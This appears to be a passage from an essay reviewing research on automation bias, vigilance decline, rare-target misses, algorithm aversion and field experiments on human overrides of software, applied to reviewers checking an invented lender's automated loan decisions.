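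Skitka's totals show that students with the aid outperformed those without it on the task as a whole. The published abstract reports the opposite, which is true only of the events on which the aid failed. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the others. The aid failed on 12% of events. If the students' behaviour had stayed the same, it would have improved their total scores until it failed on roughly a fifth. This assumes that all events matter equally, which they don't in a cockpit.

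The students often followed the aid over gauges that they all remembered were accurate. Blind faith doesn't explain this, because they thought the aid was right only about 81% of the time, when it was right about 94% of the time in announcing events and in giving instructions. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though Skitka asked them only afterwards, when some may have been looking for an excuse. In a second experiment with 144 students, some of them working in pairs, the averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six.

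In the classic experiment on complacency, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes.

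After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, people detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or changing. The participants were therefore able to see the failures, but they missed more of them when they had other tasks and the routine's reliability stayed constant.

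### Attention as a common cause

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. When people have several tasks and a system seems reliable, they shift their limited attention from it to their other work. They then miss problems that the system hasn't flagged and evidence that its instructions are wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove complacency.

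A person can also look at a display without taking it in. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of aircraft with electronic "glass cockpit" displays. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. Similarly, a loan reviewer might sincerely report having checked a payslip when they had not, so reviewers' own accounts are a poor measure of how much they check.

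The attention account fits the simulator results well, because the students had to track a target with one hand while they watched the gauges. It explains less when a person has one short task, all the evidence in view and no time pressure. A recent experiment tested teachers under similar conditions.

### Teachers and the harsh mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, recruited 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each saw one student exercise in their own subject, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and an overall mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI grader had given the overall mark.

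They also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the difference between the teacher's mark and the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of three points.

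| Wrong mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The widely reported result is that the AI label widened the gap by 22% for harsh marks and made no significant difference for lenient ones. The 22% is a difference of 0.30, adjusted for the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics, divided by 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. The interval includes both figures.

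The table also shows that most of the uncorrected error remained even without the AI label. When teachers thought that a colleague had given the harsh mark, they removed only a little more than half of the three-point error on average, compared with a little less than half under the AI label. Anchoring on the 5 may explain much of what remained, but the experiment had no group that marked the work without seeing a 5, so the size of this effect is unknown.

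*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers corrected lenient marks equally well whether the source was a machine or a person. Lenient marks were still not the safer case, because the gap was larger for them than for harsh marks under either label. The estimate for lenient marks is also too imprecise to rule out an AI effect as large as the one for harsh marks, although Goulas and colleagues report that the harsh and lenient versions differed significantly when analysed together.

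The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities or rated their own technological skills highly. In each of these groups, it widened the gap for harsh marks by between 0.44 and 0.53 points. The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, calls the pattern "counterintuitive and concerning". The pattern is less certain than her comment suggests, because some of the groups' intervals overlap, including those for younger and older teachers. This evidence doesn't justify choosing reviewers by age, but companies have little reason to assume that confident users of technology will be their best checkers.

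It is unclear why harshness should matter. The researchers argue that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence, and their analysis attributes about 73% of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. However, teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that analysis. They gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. Megalokonomou told Dolan that the biggest surprise was the gap between teachers' stated distrust of AI and their behaviour.

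If loan reviewers behaved the same way, they would be slowest to correct the system's wrongful refusals, which also never show up in repayment records.

Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so the results can't show how often teachers would have changed a correct one. The AI label might have made them worse at distinguishing correct marks from wrong ones, or just less willing to change any mark. An experiment would need to include some correct marks to tell these explanations apart.

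### The effort of correcting and the attitude to AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven were wrong.

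All participants judged whether suggestions were correct, and half also had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. The extra work made people reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions. Accuracy was 68% for those who had to supply a value and 66% for those who didn't, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors. In signal detection terms, the extra work mostly raised the threshold for rejecting a suggestion and left sensitivity, the ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, about the same.

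A business can easily end up discouraging reviewers from reversing automated decisions, for example by letting a loan reviewer confirm a decision with one click but requiring a written paragraph to reverse it. Whether this is bad depends on the error rate. If the system is accurate and reviewers often override it carelessly, a little friction could reduce total errors.

People sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. They had measured attitudes a week earlier, but only for 1,230 of the participants.

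This result seems to favour hiring sceptics, but the mix of cases matters. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so the task rewarded suspicion. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct suggestions, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 22%. With four errors in seven cases, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 68%. At the lender, where the system is wrong in 5% of cases, the sceptic would still be right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast would be right 77% of the time. (These rates are invented, and neither person should be reviewing loans.)

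Other results from the experiment give less support to a general bias. Three perfect suggestions at the start didn't make people less careful afterwards, although three may be too few to produce complacency. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect either. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. Too much trust in AI would not by itself explain such a large difference. Many people probably didn't understand the rules well enough to object. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

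### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which might be right or wrong, and could change their answer.

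In the main result, cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The trial totals also seem to include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake. Each cadet did five of the easier trials and got AI advice in about 44% of them, which comes to about 519 trials across all cadets, almost the same as the 516 in the comparison.

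For oversight, the more useful figure is how often people switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues put this at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The ratio is similar, but using 3.9% as the rate at which cadets followed bad advice would understate it by about half. The experiment covers only commission errors, since participants had no chance to overlook something that the AI hadn't mentioned.

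The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. They can't prove it, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of someone's skill.

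People in both groups changed their answers slightly more often after advice from an AI than after advice from a human analyst, but neither difference was significant. Part of what the researchers count as automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

### When following the machine is reasonable

Many of these participants had little at stake, and some had no experience of the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked at studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own field.

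This is a serious objection to applying laboratory figures to a loan office. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, and a student in a simulator faces no real crash. However, the survey counts studies without combining their results, and a small study can easily miss a moderate effect. The Greek teachers were experts doing a familiar task, and the AI label still changed their marks by a fraction of a point on a ten-point scale. An effect that small fits the survey's pattern of weaker effects among experts, though no real student's mark depended on the teachers' answers.

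A deeper objection is that a reviewer can be right to follow a usually correct machine even when some evidence points the other way. The lender's system makes 19 right decisions for every wrong one. Suppose a reviewer notices that an applicant's address doesn't match an old record. If such mismatches are ten times as common in files the system gets wrong as in files it gets right, there are ten wrong decisions for every 19 right ones among files with a mismatch. The decision still has about a 66% chance of being right, so a reviewer who wants as few errors as possible should let it stand.

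If a system is wrong in 5% of cases, reversing a decision is more likely to help than to harm only when the evidence against it is more than 19 times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones. For a system that is wrong in 1% of cases, the figure is 99. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful override, the threshold of 19 falls to 1.9, and the reviewer should act on much weaker evidence. A reviewer is biased, giving the machine "more weight than the available evidence warrants", if they still side with it once the evidence has passed the threshold.

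By this standard, the simulator experiment is strong evidence of a real failing. The gauges were never wrong, so one contrary reading was enough to show that the aid was wrong, however good its record. The list of correct and incorrect answers gave the teachers almost as conclusive a check. The public's errors in the aircraft task are much weaker evidence, because people who could barely tell the aircraft apart had little evidence of their own to weigh against the advice.

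The students could still say that they were busy and that looking at the gauges took effort. Not looking can be rational when a machine is rarely wrong, but how to weigh evidence after seeing it is a separate question.

Rational users should also rely more on a machine when they are told it has been well tested. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, which looks more like a judgement about reliability. The young members of the public responded about equally to both descriptions, ignoring information they should have used.

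A lender could test its staff for automation bias by giving two randomly chosen groups of reviewers the same files, with the same known errors, and showing only one group the system's recommendation. If the reviewers without it caught 80% of the errors and those with it caught 60%, seeing the recommendation would have reduced the share of errors caught by 20 percentage points. If both groups caught 60%, the problem would lie in the files or the reviewers' skill, and warnings about automation bias would do little good. The lender would also have to compare the groups on files the system got right, since the students in the simulator gave about six fewer correct responses because of their aid's failures but eleven more because of its help.

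## Why attention falls as the machine improves

In the experiments on automation bias, the machines were wrong far more often than most companies would accept. The flight simulator's aid failed on 12% of events, and every mark the Greek teachers saw was wrong. A loan reviewer spends whole days on decisions that are almost all correct. Errors are harder to catch in these conditions because people detect less the longer they keep watch, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Checking also takes effort and finds fewer errors as the machine improves, so even a sensible reviewer may decide to check less.

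### Long watches

British radar observers in the Second World War flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. They were highly trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review concerned with tank crews, describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer step around a dial and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline ended after 20 to 35 minutes.

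*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that managers who respond to missed errors by reminding reviewers to concentrate may see little improvement.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some experiments suggest that people raise their threshold for reporting a signal, while others suggest that they become less able to tell signals from noise. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop paying attention for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two.

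It's also unclear how far the decline extends beyond simple displays. In one experiment, it was much worse when people watched three displays. In others, with 6 to 36 sources of signals, it was small or absent over several hours, although people still missed many signals. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline results largely from the design of laboratory experiments. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that drivers of automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time, and that similar declines occur in surveillance work.

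A recent experiment used a task closer to supervising a machine. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 people supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether its actions followed a rule. The gaps between actions ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and people reacted more slowly after longer gaps. The sample is tiny. The analysis also left out actions people didn't respond to, so it can't show whether long gaps led to more misses as well.

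These experiments apply mainly to monitoring, where a warning can disappear before anyone sees it. Loan review differs because the file stays open until the reviewer closes it.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied the second kind of task, in which people search an image for a target that is usually absent. When the researchers cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

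People can miss a much larger share of targets when the targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

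The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the cases had cancer. Later, six of the hospital's 14 participating radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so the signs of those seven were visible.

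The radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were a test, so rarity wasn't the only difference between the two settings. But they had more reason to be careful with patients they believed were real, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

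Reviewers are partly right to demand stronger evidence before reversing a decision as the machine improves. When 5% of the lender's automated decisions are wrong, the evidence for a reversal must be 19 times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones. When 1% are wrong, it must be 99 times as common. But a higher threshold alone doesn't explain the mammogram results. If the radiologists had remained as good at telling cancers from healthy cases as they were in the laboratory, and had only raised their threshold until they missed 30% of cancers, their false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10% of the healthy cases. They fell only to 20%. The radiologists may therefore have also searched less thoroughly, although 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), which reports an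 experiment with 60 people, also points to lost attention.

An AI that flags suspicious cases helps people with those cases, but it can make them less careful with the rest. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested 152 non-experts, who each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The simulated AI flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 healthy images. People missed more of the cancers it failed to flag than of those it flagged, and the difference was larger when the AI gave a verdict on every image than when it marked only suspicious ones. Nobody searched without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether it made people worse overall. The result still gives a lender some reason not to print "no concerns found" beside every file its AI doesn't flag.

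Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the rare-target effect among people who label images for AI systems. In one experiment, where 10% of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling several people's judgements raised the miss rate. To see why, suppose each person independently misses 60% of targets. A majority vote of seven then misses about 71%.

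### From image search to loan files

Most rare-target experiments have covered rates of 2% to 5%, so the invented lender's 5% error rate is at the upper end of that range. But a reviewer has to look for errors as different as a misread income, a forged payslip and an unfair refusal, rather than for one kind of object, and may have to compare documents to find them. The reviewer can also work through a checklist more easily than someone scanning an image usually can.

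Feedback may matter more than any of these differences. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the expectation of finding nothing. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead start to count borderline cases as targets. Loan reviewers rarely learn the right answer promptly, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect in a loan office, and some reviewers might even become too suspicious.

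However, feedback seems to work by teaching people how rare targets are, and a lender can do the same by telling its staff that the system is 99% accurate. Loan reviewers probably also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, but nobody can estimate the size of that effect from a mammogram study.

### When looking is worth the effort

An alert reviewer may still choose not to open a file. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this choice for a recruiter who must hire good candidates and reject bad ones. The machine gives each candidate a signal s between 0 and 1, with higher values favouring hiring. For a machine of precision a, the signal has probability density a·s^(a−1) among good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) among bad ones. When a = 1, the two distributions are identical, so the signal can't help the recruiter tell the groups apart. As a grows, good candidates'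 signals gather near 1 and bad candidates' near 0.

If a share p of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with signal s is good:

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter gets a payoff of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Looking at the candidate always reveals the right decision but reduces the payoff by C, leaving 1 − C. Without looking, the expected payoff is the chance of being right, which is P for hiring and 1 − P for rejecting. The recruiter therefore looks only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

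Suppose half the candidates are good, looking lowers the recruiter's payoff by 0.2, and the signal's accuracy is 0.7. At a = 2, P is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3), or 0.70. This lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the recruiter looks and gets the decision right. At a = 3, P is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, so the recruiter hires the candidate unseen. That decision is wrong about 16% of the time, so for this candidate the better machine leads to a worse decision.

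The effect over all candidates is different. With the same costs and odds, the model gives these results:

| Precision a | Machine wrong on its own | Candidates decided unseen | Machine errors caught | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 84% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 74% | 70% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 94% | 61% | 1.2% |

The catch rate falls throughout the table, but final errors rise only at first. Dell'Acqua proves that a more precise machine can make joint decisions worse, not that it always does. For machines that are right 75% and 85% of the time, as in his experiment, the prediction depends on C, the effort of looking. If C is 0.1, the better machine raises final errors from 1.0% to 1.6%. At 0.2 it makes almost no difference, and at 0.3 it lowers them from 9.0% to 7.1%.

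This result depends heavily on the assumption that looking always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua makes the assumption for simplicity and argues that the tension remains without it. But if a recruiter who looks is right only 72% of the time, looking is worth 0.72 − 0.2, or 0.52. Accepting the candidate with a signal of 0.7 without looking is then the better choice, even at a = 2.

### The recruiter experiment

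Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to each review 44 résumés for a software job. He paid them an average of about $40 an hour, plus a bonus for accuracy. They had to pick out applicants whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. He built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which applicants qualified.

He assigned the recruiters at random to work without AI or with one of three systems, which he described as right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases. Each recruiter assessed four résumés alone and eight more for practice, with feedback. The analysis covers the remaining 32 résumés and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

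| Help received | Followed the AI | Seconds per résumé | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| AI right in about 75% of cases | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| AI right in about 85% of cases | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| AI right in over 99% of cases | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the better one, a clear difference. They didn't open significantly more sections, though, so the extra time may have gone into thinking rather than gathering information. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with none. The difference therefore seems to come more from the weaker AI slowing people down than from the better one making them less attentive.

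The main finding, that recruiters did better with the weaker AI, is based on a score that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. On that ten-point scale, the weaker AI's group was ahead by about 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments. On the yes-or-no decisions alone, the groups differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52).

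In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the writer Jason Collins draws a very different lesson from the same figures. Recruiters with the weaker AI did no better than that AI would have done alone, and those with the better AI scored 74%, when it would have scored 85% alone. The better AI alone would have beaten the recruiters in all three of these groups, and would have matched those who had a nearly perfect system but didn't always follow it. Collins concludes that companies should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

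Collins is right about this task. The recruiters had short résumés built from the same survey data that engineers had used to develop the algorithms, so they probably had little information that the software lacked. A loan reviewer who can telephone an employer about a suspicious payslip is in a better position.

If following the AI means making the same yes-or-no choice, the recruiters' behaviour also gives a rough catch rate. The averages imply that recruiters with the better AI caught about 52% of its errors and reversed 22% of its right answers, while those with the weaker AI caught about 95% and reversed 31%. A catch rate of 95% is hard to believe for people who were right 72% of the time on their own, so either following the AI was measured in a less simple way than it seems or the averages are misleading.

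Collins also has doubts about the cause. The instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have changed how people worked, and he suspects that the percentages had no effect. If so, a company might keep its reviewers alert by describing a good system more modestly. He expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a replication but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

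The study dates from 2022 and apparently remains a working paper. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 summary from the HBS AI Institute, and *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an article in *Management Science*, both cite it as one. The institute calls the results "clear and striking" but mentions no replication. Until someone repeats the experiment, the study is decent evidence that people spend less time checking a system they believe is better, but weak evidence that their decisions get worse.

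### Banks whose agents are nearly always right

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals, 34% of whom named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, more than chose any other answer. Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business told the newspaper that people's brains "tune out" when they check something every day and never find anything wrong. These are opinions rather than measurements, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar accounts from users of AI agents. One user examined a system's work at first, then became "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Users also checked more when they thought the stakes were high, so some were saving their attention for the work that mattered.

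Falling attention is not a reason for a bank to buy a worse agent. If an agent is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, 2% of decisions stay wrong. If an agent is wrong in 1% of cases, at most 1% stay wrong, even if reviewers catch none of its errors. The better agent could still be the worse choice if its remaining errors were much more expensive, or if the bank let it handle larger sums because a person signs off on each decision, since that person may by then catch very few errors.

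The bank may not notice the change either. If its agent is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, five reviewers who share 10,000 files a month would each get about two errors a month, too few to judge a reviewer by. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant. This is a useful but ambiguous warning sign, because people also get faster with practice. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the weaker AI spent about five seconds less per résumé in the second half of the main task than in the first, without becoming less accurate.

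A lender and its reviewers can also disagree about what is worth checking. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible may see little reason to open a file with a 1% chance of an error, but the lender may still want it opened if a single error is expensive enough. Even if reviewers caught every error and made none of their own, a $3.33 review would pay for itself only if an error cost more than $3,330 at one error in 1,000 decisions, or $33,300 at one in 10,000. A lender that loses $5,000 on a typical default would therefore waste money by having people check every decision of an agent that errs once in 10,000. Inattention does the most damage on large business loans and transfers, where a single error can cost enough to justify thousands of checks that find nothing.

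## Overruling a machine that was right

Reviewers who do open the file can still make things worse by reversing decisions that were right. A company needs to know whether its reviewers reverse too many decisions or too few. Managers who have heard only about automation bias may tell staff to be more sceptical of a system that the staff already distrust too much.

### Losing confidence in the better forecaster

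Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and ran five experiments on one of its causes.

In the first experiment, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of admissions officers. They used real applications to predict how well past business students had done compared with their classmates, and a statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned people to see how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, how 15 of their own had turned out, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

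People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was the more accurate forecaster in all five experiments. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better overall, yet this group was among the least likely to rely on it. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's mistakes lowered confidence in that person in only one.

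The model's errors gave people no reason to switch to their own judgement, because its forecasts missed by about 23 percentiles on average and theirs missed by about 27. Some loss of confidence was still reasonable, since many people had probably expected better from a "statistical model".

In that task the model's lead was small enough for someone to overlook after 15 forecasts. The lead was much larger in two experiments in which online workers ranked American states by airline passengers, where the workers' average error was nearly twice the model's. Seeing the model's results still made workers who had seen it beat them less willing to choose it, but the effect was significant only in the larger experiment.

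In three of the five experiments, participants had to accept or reject the model for ten forecasts at once, while a loan reviewer can accept one decision and reverse the next. The freedom to override individual decisions may itself reduce aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A company might therefore allow overrides so that its staff will cooperate, even though some of those overrides will be wrong.

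### Aversion and automation bias in one workforce

The same people can trust a machine too much in some circumstances and too little in others. The students in the flight simulator were busy and had an aid that was usually right, while the forecasters had just studied a list of the model's mistakes. A loan reviewer could approve hundreds of files with barely a look, then hear that the system had approved a fraudster and spend the next week refusing sound applicants.

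Reviewers with poor sensitivity can also miss errors and overturn right decisions without any bias for or against machines. Suppose the invented lender's reviewers catch 30% of the system's 500 monthly errors and reverse 4% of its 9,500 right decisions. They miss 350 errors and create 380 new ones. An auditor would conclude that the reviewers trust the system too much after looking only at the missed errors, or too little after looking only at the overrides.

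A recommendation can influence even people who often reject it, as studies of American bail judges show. These judges decide whether defendants go free before trial, and in many places software scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city where the software also recommends release or detention. The share of defendants released dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the risk score where the recommendation switches to detention, yet judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found a similar influence. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

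Fear of blame may be part of the reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), also by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendant misconduct barely changed. Reviewers' readiness to override can therefore change without the system or the cases getting better or worse.

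### Car parts, clearance sales and fashion prices

Some of the best business evidence on overrides comes from an American car parts retailer. Its software used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a 12-month test of the buyers' judgement, in which the retailer carried out their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

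The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall because the vast majority of the parts were established or in decline. For products new to the market, they raised profit by more than 23%.

The buyers probably did better with new products because they had information the software lacked. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, so an independent retailer sees few early sales. The dealers buy from the manufacturers, and the retailer's buyers talk to those manufacturers all the time. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme profits and losses, the buyers' advantage on new products shrank considerably but remained significant, so a small number of very good overrides seems to account for part of that advantage.

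Letting buyers override the software only for new products would keep most of what they contribute. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggest another division of labour, in which buyers choose which products to stock and the software decides which stores get them.

At the fashion retailer Zara, managers overrode the software because they were still pursuing an older goal. Zara's system recommends weekly price cuts during clearance sales to maximise revenue, and a 2008 trial in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that during the winter 2010 sales, managers followed the recommended price in 61.0% of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% where franchisees did. The median recommendation was no further cut, while managers' median cut was about 20%.

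Before the system arrived, managers cut prices whenever stock looked likely to outlast the sale. They kept doing this, although leaving some clothes unsold can bring in more money than discounting until everything sells. Each extra week the stock would last made an override about one percentage point more likely. The managers seem to have judged the prices by the figures they were used to watching. They weren't protecting their bonuses, because their pay depended on revenue.

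Workload affected the two groups differently. For each additional price a manager had to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override, and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. The second effect was statistically weaker, but the difference suggests that busy reviewers do not always defer to the machine.

Zara then changed the screen to show managers a measure of their revenue, which had no clear effect. A year later, it added the figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with managers of Zara's own stores. Adherence rose most among managers who had followed the system least and fell slightly among those who had followed it most, though some movement towards the average is likely whenever researchers group people by an earlier score. Caro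 and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also didn't test individual overrides at random, so their evidence that the overrides lost money is less direct than the evidence from the car-parts retailer.

The online fashion retailer Zalando has tested overrides on a larger scale. Its software sets most prices, but category managers can impose deeper discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the company blocked some of these discounts at random. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

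The first experiment, on 32,000 products in 12 countries, blocked only the discounts that a company measure predicted would do badly. This significantly raised profit. The second, on 650,000 products in eight countries, blocked discounts regardless of their predicted quality. This lowered revenue and had no significant effect on profit. The discounts that the measure rated highly did increase profit, so a company that blocked every override would have lost that gain.

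Zalando's software has little sales history for many products, so the company's managers may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. The managers, however, choose the same discount for every country, while the software can set a different price in each. Zalando's results are consistent with people helping when data are scarce, but the car-parts experiment is better evidence for this because the researchers compared new products with old ones.

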